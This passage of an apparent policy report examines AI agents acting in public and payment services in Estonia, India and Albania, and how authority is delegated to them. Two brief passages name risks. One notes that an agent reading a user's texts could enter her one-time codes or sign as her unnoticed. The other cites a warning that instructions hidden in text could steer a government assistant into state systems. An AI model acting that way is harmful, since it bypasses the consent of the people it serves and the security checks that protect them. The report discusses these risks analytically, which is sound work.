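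Almost all of this is about answering questions. *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Authority (RIA in Estonian) last updated in June 2026, describes an assistant that helps people find information about public services and refers them to a customer service representative when it can't help. Agents that file applications or make bookings come later in the roadmap. To measure success, the project tracks how often people bring questions to institutions and how many get a correct answer. The OECD entry notes that a correct answer may still leave the user dissatisfied. Apolitical found few published results, so it is hard to judge even how well Bürokratt answers questions.

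A lack of digital infrastructure can't be the main reason, because Bürokratt runs in the state's own cloud and can use the state's login service, which puts it in a much better position than an outside agent. Hosting costs an institution only about €150 a month, plus a charge for language models. But each institution has to collect and clean the data its assistant will use, and Apolitical reports that the programme has struggled to bring partners into the network. State-funded AI projects must also pass data protection and security checks and use the national Data Tracker, which records access to personal data. The OECD entry describes the approach as "measure ten times, cut once" and acknowledges that it takes longer.

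In November 2026, Estonia's justice and digital ministry published an assessment of popular AI applications. The ministry advised institutions, businesses and residents never to use three of them and put Bürokratt on its yellow list, according to *Министерство предостерегло от использования трех ИИ-приложений. Bürokratt получил желтую отметку* (2026), an article in the Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости.

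Another criticism concerns who has a say in the project. França (2026) examined strategies, web pages, technical reports and newspaper articles about Bürokratt from 2020 to 2025 for her University of Tartu master's thesis, *Democratic Legitimacy of algorithmic public services across Citizen–System Interfaces*. She looked for the project's ties to elected politicians, members of participating organisations, citizens in general and democratic rules. Ministers' sponsorship and national AI strategies tied it strongly to politicians. The documents often described citizens as users who would benefit from better services, but seldom as people who could influence or contest the system. França concludes that Bürokratt's legitimacy rests largely on efficient services, state capacity and Estonia's reputation for digital government.

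Her evidence consists of public documents, many written by the institutions that run or promote the project. Such documents tend to emphasize benefits and may leave out influence that people had through complaints or user tests. Even so, the lack of procedures for contesting the system would matter more if Bürokratt began to act. A person who gets a poor answer can ask someone else, but if the assistant files an application with the wrong institution, the applicant may miss a deadline and would then need to know who designed the routing and how to challenge it.

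### Claude Code and a tax payment

The best-known example of an agent acting in Estonia came from a private developer rather than the state. According to second-hand accounts, in March 2026 Stefano Amorelli had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, pay tax through the tax board and the bank LHV. Claude Code can run commands on its user's computer. Amorelli does not appear to have published an account of the demonstration. The closest first-hand source is the documentation for his free software, *Estonia AI Kit*, which has no connection with the Estonian government.

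Amorelli's earlier version included an MCP server for the tax board that worked only with invented data. He marked it as not ready for use, giving the reason "X-Road auth needed". The later version has a command-line tool that avoids the problem by logging in as the taxpayer. It displays a Smart-ID QR code, which the taxpayer scans before confirming the login with a PIN. All state services that use Smart-ID have required these steps for logins on a computer since February 2026, according to a notice from Transpordiamet, the transport authority, *Starting February 26, authentication to e-services with Smart-ID has changed* (2026).

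After the login, the documented commands for the tax board can list the user's payroll declarations and show the details of one, but they don't file or amend anything. A second tool logs in to LHV, also with Smart-ID, and can list accounts and transactions and make ordinary euro payments. Each tool comes with written instructions for Claude Code on how to use it.

An agent could use these tools to pay tax by reading the amount in a declaration and ordering a transfer to the tax board's bank account. The Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *Payment of taxes* confirms that taxpayers pay into such an account, with a reference number where the claim has one. The bank would move the money and the board would record it on arrival like any other payment, so the agent would not change the board's records directly.

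Amorelli doesn't document whether LHV asked for a PIN for each payment, so it is unclear how far Claude Code acted by itself. If LHV did ask, Amorelli approved each payment and the agent only prepared it. Otherwise, a single login let the agent send money until the session ended, after about 30 minutes.

In either case the agent used Amorelli's own credentials, so it worked in a borrowed session like Marta's. The agent made no visible use of X-Road. The demonstration was possible because one strong electronic login works at both the tax board and the bank, and software can operate the online services behind it.

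Single sign-on may also make borrowed sessions riskier. The tax portal has joined the state's single sign-on service, and the Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *Signing in to the e-services environment* explains that one login now opens every connected government service within a session. A person who gives an agent a browser session to look at a tax return may also be giving it access to those other services. People can at least manage their active sessions on a page run by the state authentication service.

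In July 2026 LHV introduced its own connection for AI tools, based on MCP. LHV's *Banking moves into AI assistants* (2026) describes how a customer logs in, consents, and chooses which data to share with which tool. Access lasts 30 days, and the customer can withdraw it at any time. The tool can retrieve account information but can't make payments or change settings. According to the technology site am.ee, the permissions have names such as "accounts:read" and "transactions:read".

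An agent can do less through this connection than with Amorelli's payment tool, but the bank knows it is dealing with a connected tool and can enforce the limits the customer has agreed to. LHV could add a separate permission for payments later, and its chief technology officer calls the integration only the beginning.

### An inventory of possible actions

Luukas Ilves argues that Estonia can extend this kind of limited authority to public services without much new machinery. In *Built for Delegation* (2026), a personal essay, he calls the government's plan for agent identities modest because it builds on existing arrangements for identity and delegated authority and gives agents no new rights or legal personhood. Until the government introduces those identities, an agent in Estonia can do roughly the following.

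| Where the agent works | Read | Change | Sign or confirm | What blocks the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bürokratt | Sources chosen by each institution | No | No | Filing and booking are still plans |
| LHV's own AI connection | Account data, for 30 days at a time | No | No | The bank offers only read permissions |
| LHV through Amorelli's tool | Accounts and transactions | Payments, perhaps with a PIN for each | Only the customer | The session ends after about 30 minutes |
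| Tax board through Amorelli's tool | Payroll declarations | No documented command | Only the taxpayer | The tool has no command for filing, and the board can't recognise an agent |
| e-Financials through the unofficial server | A company's accounts | Bookkeeping | Only a person can sign the annual report | Signing needs a personal credential |
| Business register portal, in a director's session | The director's companies | Can prepare an application | Only the director | Signing needs an ID card, Smart-ID or Mobile-ID |
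| X-Road, for a citizen's own agent | No | No | No | Only member organisations can connect, and each register decides which of them to admit |
| X-Road, for an agent inside a member organisation | Services open to that organisation | Where the register offers a service that writes | The organisation's signature, added automatically | Access rights, the law and the organisation's own controls |

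## India: what national identity and payment systems let an agent do

India Stack is a set of national systems for identity, documents, financial data and payments, which banks, companies and authorities use through APIs. In Estonia, an agent without its user's PIN can mostly only read information and prepare actions, but since October 2025 India's payment rules have allowed bank customers to let software spend small sums without a PIN for each payment. India Stack has no equivalent way to let software apply for a ration card or a trading licence.

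### What each part makes possible

Suppose a tailor applies for a small business loan. She can use nearly every part of India Stack to do so, and an agent helping her could too, within limits.

The lender checks the tailor's identity through Aadhaar, a 12-digit number that the state issues after recording a resident's fingerprints, irises and photograph. The lender sends her number to the Aadhaar system with a fingerprint or a one-time code from her phone, and the system confirms or denies the match. *India's Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026), a government briefing from the Press Information Bureau, reports more than 1.44 billion Aadhaar numbers generated by March 2026 and over 27 billion authentications in the financial year 2024–25. A match shows that the tailor, or someone with her phone, was present, but not what she agreed to. An agent has no fingerprint, but one that can read her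 text messages could enter the code itself, and the lender would not know that she hadn't entered it.

DigiLocker fetches documents. Authorities issue certificates and licences to it electronically, and the user decides which to share. It had 676 million users in March 2026, and authorities had issued more than 9.5 billion documents through it.

The Account Aggregator system lets the lender get the tailor's bank statements with her consent. A licensed intermediary, the account aggregator, sends her a standard electronic consent form that states which data the lender will get, for what purpose, how often and until when. Once she agrees, the bank sends the encrypted data through the aggregator, which can't read it. India's finance ministry said in September 2025 that about 112 million people had linked their accounts. The consent form is a close model for an agent's delegation, because it specifies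 the data and actions covered and any limits on them. But only firms under a financial regulator can receive the data, so the tailor's own agent can't request her statements this way.

She signs the loan agreement with eSign. She authenticates through Aadhaar, and a licensed provider creates a signing key for that one signature, which is valid under India's information technology law. As in Estonia, she is meant to sign personally, but an agent that obtained the authentication code could sign as her.

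The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) handles payments by connecting accounts at different banks, so a customer can pay from almost any payment app in seconds. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs UPI, which had 741 banks in July 2026, according to Press Information Bureau's *UPI* (2026). In August, UPI processed 24.51 billion payments worth 29.82 trillion rupees, about $314 billion.

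The state also publishes interfaces for many other services. API Setu, a government catalogue, listed 8,036 APIs in March 2026, and the government's UMANG app offered more than 2,400 services, including scholarship applications and pension claims. The number of APIs doesn't show how many can change a record. India's statistics server, for example, only returns data.

### UPI Circle: letting someone else pay

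A customer normally approves each UPI payment with a PIN. NPCI and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, have made exceptions, first for recurring bills and later for very small purchases. The two exceptions that matter most for agents were designed for human users.

NPCI introduced UPI Circle in August 2024 for people who relied on cash because they didn't manage their own bank account. It lets an account holder allow another person, the secondary user, to pay from the account. NPCI's *Introduction of “UPI Circle”* (2024) describes two forms of delegation. Under partial delegation, the secondary user starts a payment and the account holder completes it with a PIN. Google's *Pocket Money on UPI Circle* says the account holder has 10 minutes to accept in Google Pay. Under full delegation, the secondary user can complete payments alone, within limits.

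In October 2025 NPCI extended UPI Circle to devices such as watches and televisions, and to software profiles, including AI-based ones. Dubey's *UPI on Internet of Things* summarises the rules, and Paytm's *All UPI Circle Transaction Limits* describes what the customer sees.

1. The customer scans a code with her UPI app, which shows the type of device or software and its unique ID. The two devices have to be physically close to each other.
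2. She consents to the link and sets a spending limit.
3. She confirms with her PIN, fingerprint or face.
4. For the first 24 hours, the assistant can spend no more than Rs 5,000 in total.
5. When the assistant orders a payment, the payment provider on its side checks the ID recorded at registration. The customer's bank checks the ID and the authorisation again before it debits the account.
6. The payment appears in her UPI app, where she can also lower the limit or remove the assistant. The link lapses if the assistant stays inactive for six months.

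The caps are Rs 5,000 (about $53) per payment and Rs 15,000 (about $158) per month. They match the caps NPCI set for human secondary users under full delegation, which NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024) confirms. A popular tax website gives a monthly limit of Rs 25,000, apparently because of a misprinted rupee sign.

The monthly cap applies to each device or software profile, and a customer can link up to five. The most she could lose in a month is therefore the sum of the limits she sets for them, which would be Rs 75,000 if she gave all five the maximum.

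The assistant can pay only merchants in India, not other people. Even if a tax office accepts payments as a merchant, the assistant can pay it no more than Rs 5,000 at a time, while the taxpayer herself can send up to Rs 500,000 by UPI.

NPCI must approve each type of device or software, but Dubey found no clear statement of which types would qualify. The account holder also remains liable for what the assistant spends. Existing RBI rules entitle customers to a timely reversal and compensation when a payment fails, but not when the payment succeeds and the goods are wrong. In that case, the customer would have to use the online dispute procedure and argue that the assistant exceeded its authority or misunderstood her, and Dubey expects such disputes to arise.

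### UPI Reserve Pay: setting money aside

The RBI announced the idea behind Reserve Pay in December 2022. The customer sets aside an amount for one merchant, which can then take several payments from that amount. Panda reported in *RBI introduces single-block-and-multiple debits functionality in UPI* that this was meant to make online shopping and investing in securities easier.

NPCI's *Brand Guideline*, written for companies that offer the feature, and the merchant instructions in Cashfree's *Reserve Pay* show how this works.

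1. In the merchant's app, the customer chooses Reserve Pay, an amount and an end date.
2. Her UPI app opens. She selects a bank account or credit line and approves the block.
3. The reserved sum stays in her account, but she can't spend it elsewhere.
4. With each purchase, the merchant debits part of the sum, and she receives a notification.
5. The merchant can refund an individual charge, release what is left or cancel the arrangement.

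The maximum is Rs 10,000 for up to 90 days.

An agent can use such a block to buy something once a condition is met, for example when the price of rice falls below a certain level. The bank can check that the charge comes from the right merchant, fits within the remaining amount and arrives before the end date. It doesn't check the price of rice, so the customer has to rely on the agent or the merchant to apply her condition correctly.

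Sources also disagree about where a customer can cancel a Reserve Pay block. NPCI's guide shows her cancelling it in either the merchant's app or her UPI app. *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs*, from Pine Labs, a payment company that offers the feature, says customers won't find a cancel option in the UPI app. If that is still true, a customer in a dispute with a merchant can't simply withdraw the authority from her UPI app. Before letting an agent use Reserve Pay, a bank should test the cancel button in each app it supports.

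Similar problems have already occurred with UPI Autopay, the older feature for recurring bills. The RBI asked NPCI to examine a rise in complaints about wrong debits and difficulty cancelling, according to Angel One's *RBI Asks NPCI To Review Rise in UPI Autopay Debit Complaints* (2026), a broker's summary of a newspaper report. An agent that chooses what to buy and when gives customers more to dispute than these fixed-schedule payments do.

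### From features for people to purchases by agents

Together, UPI Circle and Reserve Pay let an agent shop without asking for a PIN each time. UPI Circle limits how much a given payer can spend, and Reserve Pay limits how much a given merchant can take.

In October 2025, the Indian payment company Razorpay announced a pilot with NPCI and OpenAI for payments inside ChatGPT (Razorpay, 2025). According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *UPI Meets ChatGPT in India's Agentic Payments Pilot*, the pilot uses both features, its first banks include Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank, and the online grocer Bigbasket is an early merchant.

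Pine Labs went further in June 2026 with P3P, a protocol that lets an agent choose, negotiate and pay by itself after the customer authorises it once. The first platform to use P3P was Gullak, where customers can have an agent buy gold at a target price, according to ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026). So agents in India could make unattended payments before NPCI had a common standard for them, though ANI named only one live platform.

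### The planned Unified Agent Protocol

With separate arrangements like these, each bank or merchant has to decide for itself which agents to trust. NPCI's Unified Agent Protocol addresses this with a common way to register agents, verify them and authorise their payments over the existing UPI system.

NPCI had planned to launch the protocol on 10 September 2026 at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai. The evening before, NPCI told the industry that the launch was on hold, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). The newspaper's five unnamed sources said NPCI was waiting for clearance from the RBI. Two of them expected NPCI to work through the remaining concerns over the next few months and then seek approval again. The work focuses on user protection, liability when agents go wrong, and governance standards. NPCI did not reply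 to the newspaper. By early December, there was no report of a launch or a published text.

NPCI launched two other AI products at the event, AiNxt and AtOM. They automate companies' internal workflows (Business Standard, *NPCI launches two new agentic AI platforms*, 2026) and don't give consumers' agents permission to pay.

Information about the protocol therefore comes from press reports, mostly with unnamed sources. An agent could belong to a merchant, a payment app or a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. According to Outlook Business' *India Plans AI-Powered UPI Payments Framework Through Unified Agent Protocol*, NPCI would check whether a payment request is genuine but would not see what the customer is buying. This would protect privacy, but NPCI couldn't notice an agent ordering 50 bags of rice instead of five if the total stayed under the cap.

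Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Allow AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), a Reuters report, says the protocol for these payments should build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay. Customers would set rules on when an agent may pay and how much.

| | UPI Circle for software | Reserve Pay | Unified Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Reported plan, on hold |
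| Who can take money from the account | A linked software profile of a type NPCI approves | The merchant for which the customer reserved it | An agent that NPCI's system has registered and verified |
| Limit | Rs 5,000 per payment, Rs 15,000 per month | Rs 10,000 for up to 90 days | Spending limits with no published figures; the Reserve Pay limit may change for agents |
| Where the money can go | Merchants in India | One merchant | Probably groceries and other small purchases first |
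| How authority ends | The customer removes the link, or six months pass without use | The customer or merchant cancels, or the end date passes | No published rule |
| Who bears a loss | The account holder, subject to the dispute procedure | Existing UPI dispute rules | A liability framework, with no details yet |

A complete register would record which software NPCI has approved and who operates it. *印度為UPI支付引進AI代理註冊 強化金融科技監管* (2026), a news report from Taiwan's 商傳媒, points out that this doesn't settle whether the customer consented to a particular purchase or who pays if a registered agent makes an error.

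The technology largely exists, since P3P already works over UPI. If Business Standard's account is right, the delay is over liability and user protection, which NPCI is still working on and which faster software won't resolve.

### Why payments moved first

Payments are simple to delegate because the bank needs to know who is paying whom and how much, and it can instantly check the amount against a cap. Entitlement to subsidised food is harder because it may depend on income, land, vehicles and who lives in the household, and official records of these are often old or wrong. For some licences, an officer may also have to judge whether a kitchen is safe.

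The risk also differs because the tailor can decide to risk Rs 5,000 of her own money, and a merchant can refund it. When an authority's software wrongly removes a family from the food programme, the family hasn't agreed to that risk, and a later correction doesn't replace the meals it missed.

How a service is organised probably matters as much. NPCI can write one rule for every bank on UPI, with the RBI's approval. Welfare and licensing involve central ministries, state governments and local offices, each with its own forms and databases. Payment companies and online shops also expect to earn money from agents, while few businesses have a comparable reason to make ration card applications easier.

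These reasons explain the delay in automating decisions better than the delay in automating applications. An agent that submits a scholarship form doesn't decide who gets the scholarship, and a person can withdraw a mistaken form. India could delegate narrow authority to such agents, as it has for payments, but the departments behind those 2,400 services lack a shared way to recognise an agent and check its limits.

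India has long used software before and after the decision to grant a welfare benefit, to check eligibility against linked databases and to send the money straight to bank accounts. These transfers totalled Rs 49.09 trillion by January 2026. The Press Information Bureau puts the savings at more than Rs 4.31 trillion between 2015 and March 2024, which it attributes to fewer duplicate and fake beneficiaries and less leakage. Such a figure can overstate the benefit, because removing an eligible person from the list also reduces spending. Two cases from before AI agents show how eligible people were removed.

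### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, distributes subsidised grain through private ration shops. Some dealers kept part of the grain and recorded it as sold. To prevent this, the state introduced machines that checked a household member's identity through Aadhaar, usually by fingerprint, before the household could collect its ration.

In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) worked with the state government to test the requirement's effect. In a programme with about 15 million beneficiaries, they randomly assigned 87 sub-districts to introduce the requirement in 2016 and 45 to introduce it the following year. Because the assignment was random, differences between the two groups can be attributed to the requirement.

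On average, the check didn't reduce leakage or government spending, and households received about as much food as before. Their cost of collecting the food rose 17%, counting such things as extra trips to the shop. But for the roughly 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the study began, the value of what they received fell by about 10%.

Larger effects came in mid-2017, when the state began using the machines' records to work out how much grain each shop should still have and reduced its next delivery accordingly. The value of grain sent out fell by 18% in the areas that had only just introduced the check and by 36% in those that had used it longer. Most of the reduction came out of leakage, but between a fifth and a third came out of what households received. Dealers who had already sold off the grain that the records showed in stock had less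 to hand out, and passed some of the shortage on to customers. The evidence for these effects is weaker than for the earlier change, because this one took effect everywhere at once, so the researchers had to compare the periods before and after it.

The researchers also examined ration cards that the Jharkhand government had deleted. The government said it had cancelled more than a million fake cards, but close to 90% of the deleted cards in the study's sample belonged to real households. Some of these households may have been ineligible for other reasons.

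The Aadhaar authority said the law already protected people from exclusion. Reports said that an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand had starved to death when her family lost its ration card, though the state government said she had died of malaria. In October 2017, after these reports, the authority told officials not to refuse benefits to people who had no Aadhaar number or whose authentication failed. Ration shops were to accept other identification and record the exception. The instruction was sensible, but it helped a household only if the dealer knew about it and followed it.

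An agent helping one of the unlinked households could have found that the link was missing and perhaps requested a correction. But it couldn't have collected the grain, because the shop's machine required a match that the database did not contain.

### Mistaken matches in Telangana

Samagra Vedika, a system in the southern state of Telangana, made a different kind of error. It combines records from many departments to build a profile of each person, including any vehicles and property they own. Since the departments don't all use the same identification number, it compares names, addresses and other details to decide which records belong to the same person. Officials used these profiles to find people who were too well off for benefits.

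*How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi, 2024), an investigation for Al Jazeera, describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad. Her family lost its ration card because the system recorded her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, as a car owner. The car belonged to a man named Syed Hyder Ali. The mistake came from linking records that may each have been correct.

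Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected about 142,000 new applications, without notifying the households. Samagra Vedika came into use during that period, so not all of these decisions can be attributed to it. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to carry out field checks of the cards it had cancelled since 2016. The state received 491,899 requests for a new check. Of the first 205,734 it processed, it found 15,471 households eligible, or 7.5%. That rate can't be applied directly to all cancelled cards, because people who believed they had been wronged were more likely to ask for a check. Others may never have heard about it, or may have moved or died by then.

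Telangana's government defended the cancellations, saying they removed duplicate and ineligible cards, and had earlier presented the system as a success against fraud. When the reporters requested the source code, the state refused, citing the rights of Posidex, which supplied the software. A household that learned it had lost its card for supposedly owning a car could therefore show that it owned none, but it couldn't find out how the system had matched the names or whether the same rule had cancelled its neighbours' cards.

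## Albania and Ukraine: a national portal with the state's own assistant

Albania and Ukraine have each put a state assistant on the national portal, where the user has already logged in and the operator controls the connections. This avoids the need to get permission from each bank or register, as an outside agent must in Estonia and India. Albania's assistant, Diella, has also held the title of minister since September 2025, with public procurement as its declared field.

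### What e-Albania offers

Albanians can apply for hundreds of state services through a portal called e-Albania. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) runs the portal, along with public databases and other state IT systems (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

Suppose a student needs a certificate showing who belongs to her family. She logs in to the portal and chooses the certificate. The portal retrieves her entry from the civil register through the Government Gateway, the platform that links state registers. It then puts the entry into a fixed template and adds an electronic seal, which shows which authority issued the document and that nobody has altered it since. Her university can check the seal, so she doesn't need to have the certificate stamped at a service counter.

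Albania's government often repeats that 95% of its services are online. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper for the European Movement Albania, cites the state's 2022 digital strategy for the figure. The figure appears to count types of service that people can request through the portal, so a certificate that thousands of people order would count the same as a permit that a few firms need. A service can also be online while an official still reads and decides each application. The percentage therefore doesn't show how many services can be provided from a register alone, which are the ones an agent could complete from request to result.

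In May 2022 the Albanian government closed most of its service counters, so even people who struggled with computers had to use the portal. EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies, reports that 88% of Albanians are online but only 32% have basic digital skills. An assistant that takes spoken requests therefore makes sense there.

### What Diella did on the portal

Diella, which AKSHI developed with Microsoft, started on e-Albania in January 2025. Users could ask it by voice to guide them through an application or help them obtain a document. EUISS found signs that it runs on OpenAI models in Microsoft's cloud, though no official document confirmed this.

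When Diella became a minister, Brussels Signal (2025) repeated a France 24 report that, according to officials, Diella had helped issue 36,600 documents and provided nearly 1,000 services. The Albanian Government's page on Diella gives 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents that carried its digital seal. The two document counts are close, but both come from the government.

The page doesn't mention the 1,000 services. The figure probably refers to the number of different services Diella could help with. If it counted individual requests, it would be hard to reconcile with the 36,600 documents, since issuing a document is itself a service. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, an Associated Press report (Semini, 2025), mentions about a million inquiries and documents, which appears to be the sum of the two official counts.

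There was about one sealed document for every 27 interactions, so people probably used Diella mostly to ask questions. But the government doesn't define an interaction, and one request may take several. A seal also doesn't show whether the assistant handled the whole request or only led the user to the right form. The official page gives no figures for wrong answers, wrong documents or abandoned requests, so nobody outside the government can tell how reliable Diella was before its promotion.

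### The appointment

Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet on 11 September 2025. A week later the avatar gave a three-minute speech to parliament from two large screens. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

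Diella's legal position is weaker than its title suggests. President Bajram Begaj's official list of ministers doesn't include Diella and instead makes Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*, an Associated Press story carried by Value the Markets, reports that Begaj avoided calling the role a ministerial post when journalists asked him about the constitution. The constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, a summary by the law firm Akin, reports that observers therefore view the appointment as symbolic.

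The title gave Diella no new connection to any register and no power to award a contract. It did establish that Rama is accountable for the assistant. The presidential document doesn't specify who is accountable for a contract award, which a company that loses a tender would want to know.

### What Diella does in tenders now

There is no public evidence that Diella has scored a bid in a real tender. In February 2026, Shehu described it as technically still a chatbot. Kalemi (2026) reported for the public broadcaster, in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, that the avatar helped present a new model of centralised procurement on 17 November. In his speech at the event, included in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system and that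 Diella was "being prepared" for its part in it.

Under the plan, each business will have a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers, so bidders will no longer have to collect certificates from different offices. Diella is also meant to oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits, and the examination and evaluation of bids. According to the government's summary of the event, humans will still make the decisions.

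It is unclear when Albania will start using AI in procurement. A 7 October headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) says the economy minister promised it "within autumn", but the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* says the same minister is aiming for autumn next year. Rama's system had still not been built in mid-November, so 2027 is more plausible.

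It is also unclear whether the tender software will share anything with Diella besides the name. Brojka understood in May 2026 that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for tenders, but AKSHI hadn't answered her questions. Rama has since announced a second assistant, Gjoni, which will join Diella in the new system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. Anyone judging the project should ask for each system's name, supplier and permissions, because the software can change while the avatar stays the same.

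Descriptions of Diella's role differ too. When Rama announced the appointment, he said that AI would take over the choice of winning bidders from ministries step by step, according to Brussels Signal. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), another law firm's note, lists four tasks for Diella:

- drafting the terms of reference
- specifying who is eligible to bid
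- setting price limits
- checking that documents are complete and valid

A human expert would review each output, and the system would leave an audit trail. The list doesn't include comparing bids, although the same note describes Diella as a system that would evaluate tenders, and Rama also gave it a role in evaluating them in his November speech.

### What the law and the data allow

Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to permit AI. According to Brojka, authorities may use it to help draft tender documents, to support electronic auctions and similar purchasing systems, to freeze and unfreeze tenders when someone files a complaint, and to monitor how suppliers carry out contracts. She finds the amendments "permissive and not specific". They don't specify how the state will choose or monitor an AI system, or which institution is liable when it goes wrong. They also don't clearly permit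 AI to score bids. Shortly before Rama's speech, the government approved another procurement bill, which may change this.

For now, officials award the contracts, so the authority that makes an award is presumably accountable for it in the usual way. It will be harder to hold the authority accountable once an official signs a ranking that software has produced.

Albania has enough procurement data to calculate national statistics. Rama said 23% of contracts drew only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU in 2025. He also promised that future notices would follow the EU's standard electronic forms, which would make tenders easier for software to read. But Brojka points out that some historical data isn't digital, and she advises the procurement agency to check the quantity and quality of the data before anyone trains a model on it. Authorities also classify some AKSHI tenders as state secrets,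 which keeps them out of any public dataset.

The planned connection to the 40 registers is for the state's own system. Rama described what Diella will do with a bidder's file, but not whether a company's own agent could query that file or submit an offer through an interface. Albania's 62nd place in RADAR doesn't show whether this will be possible, because the agents in that study stopped at the login of a different service.

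### Why a certificate is easier than a bid

To issue the student's certificate, the portal has to identify her, find her entry and copy it. Two clerks using the same register should produce the same document. If it contains a mistake, the student can probably spot it, and correcting it takes nothing away from another applicant.

A tender contains some tasks of this kind and several that are quite different.

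| Question in a tender | Where the answer comes from | Can a register settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the bidder owe taxes? | The tax register | Yes, if the entry is up to date |
| Is the bid complete? | The tender's checklist | Partly, where registers hold the documents |
| What should the new system or road be able to do? | The buyer's needs | No |
| What is a reasonable maximum price? | Market prices and earlier contracts | Partly, and earlier prices may be inflated |
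| Which technical proposal is better? | Experts who apply the criteria | No |
| Did the bidders compete freely? | Facts that may be in no file | No |

The planned virtual file would help with the first two questions. It could be a real improvement, because an official would no longer be able to lose a certificate or reject an honest bidder over a missing stamp. The file needs good registers and fairly little AI.

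To choose between proposals, someone has to decide how much a longer guarantee is worth, or whether a low price is a bargain or a sign that the supplier will fail. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed thought AI could help evaluators by asking guiding questions, or by replacing words such as "sufficient" with numbers. This would make the scoring more uniform, but someone still has to choose the numbers, and a person who wants a particular company to win can write the criteria to fit it.

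If companies won past contracts through hidden corruption, a model trained on those awards may also keep favoring them. Brojka warns that this would make the corruption look legitimate. The portal doesn't have this problem when it copies a family certificate, because it doesn't learn from earlier certificates what the next one should contain.

### The government's case and the objections

Rama's argument starts from corruption, a problem few Albanians would deny. EUISS reports that one in four users of public services admitted to paying a bribe in the previous 12 months. Brojka cites 30 former high officials prosecuted and 10 convicted in corruption cases. Software has no relatives to favour and can't be threatened or bribed. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". A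 good audit trail would also help investigators see who changed a specification and when.

The promise is too strong, since people still write the rules, supply the data and approve the result. A more reasonable claim is that automatic checks give officials fewer chances to ask for bribes. Rama's figures suggest how much a government can do without AI. Contracts negotiated directly, without prior publication, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and Diella played no part in that drop. The figures don't rule out rigging in tenders that look competitive on paper.

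The main opposition party considers Diella's ministerial status unconstitutional. Some opponents also believe it will help the government hide corruption, although Semini notes that they didn't explain how. DW quotes Artan Fuga, a communications professor, who sees the appointment as a distraction that got the opposition to debate an avatar instead of the government's programme.

EUISS makes a more practical objection to the assurance that humans will decide. The assistant will have sorted, ranked and summarised the material before an official sees it. If its summary of one bid omits a weakness, the official may approve the wrong winner in good faith. Reviewers would need to see the original bids, and someone would have to check regularly how often they disagree with the software. A disagreement rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers aren't reading the bids.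 IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports the government's assurance that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but by August the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

Anila Bisha, the actor who lent Diella her face and voice, says in a court filing that she agreed in December 2024 to their use for one year in the e-Albania assistant, and that nobody told her about the ministerial role. She is seeking €1 million in damages, and the government says her claim has no basis. Whoever wins, the case shows how easily a state can move an assistant from answering questions to representing the government without revisiting the original permissions.

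### One portal and one agency

On 15 July 2022, about ten weeks after the counters closed, a cyberattack forced the Albanian government to take e-Albania and other official sites offline. The attackers encrypted files and used disk-wiping software. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA attributed the attack to Iranian state hackers, who had entered the government's network about 14 months earlier. Iran denied responsibility. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in September, and a second wave of attacks followed that month.

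The attack did not involve AI, but it shows the risk of relying on one portal. While the portal is down, neither a citizen nor an assistant that depends on it can order a certificate. An assistant also gives attackers another way in. EUISS warns that they could use stolen credentials, or instructions hidden in a text the assistant reads, to reach government systems through the assistant's internal interfaces. Someone who had been in the network for 14 months could do more damage through an assistant that can change records than through one that only answers questions. A state that plans such an assistant should therefore keep some way to apply without it, and test whether staff can run the most urgent services by hand.

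AKSHI has since become the subject of a criminal case. In December 2025 a special court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior AKSHI officials at the request of SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime. SPAK has investigated 19 AKSHI tenders worth up to about €59 million in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that a criminal group and senior officials chose winners in advance and inflated prices. They also suspect that members of the group kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

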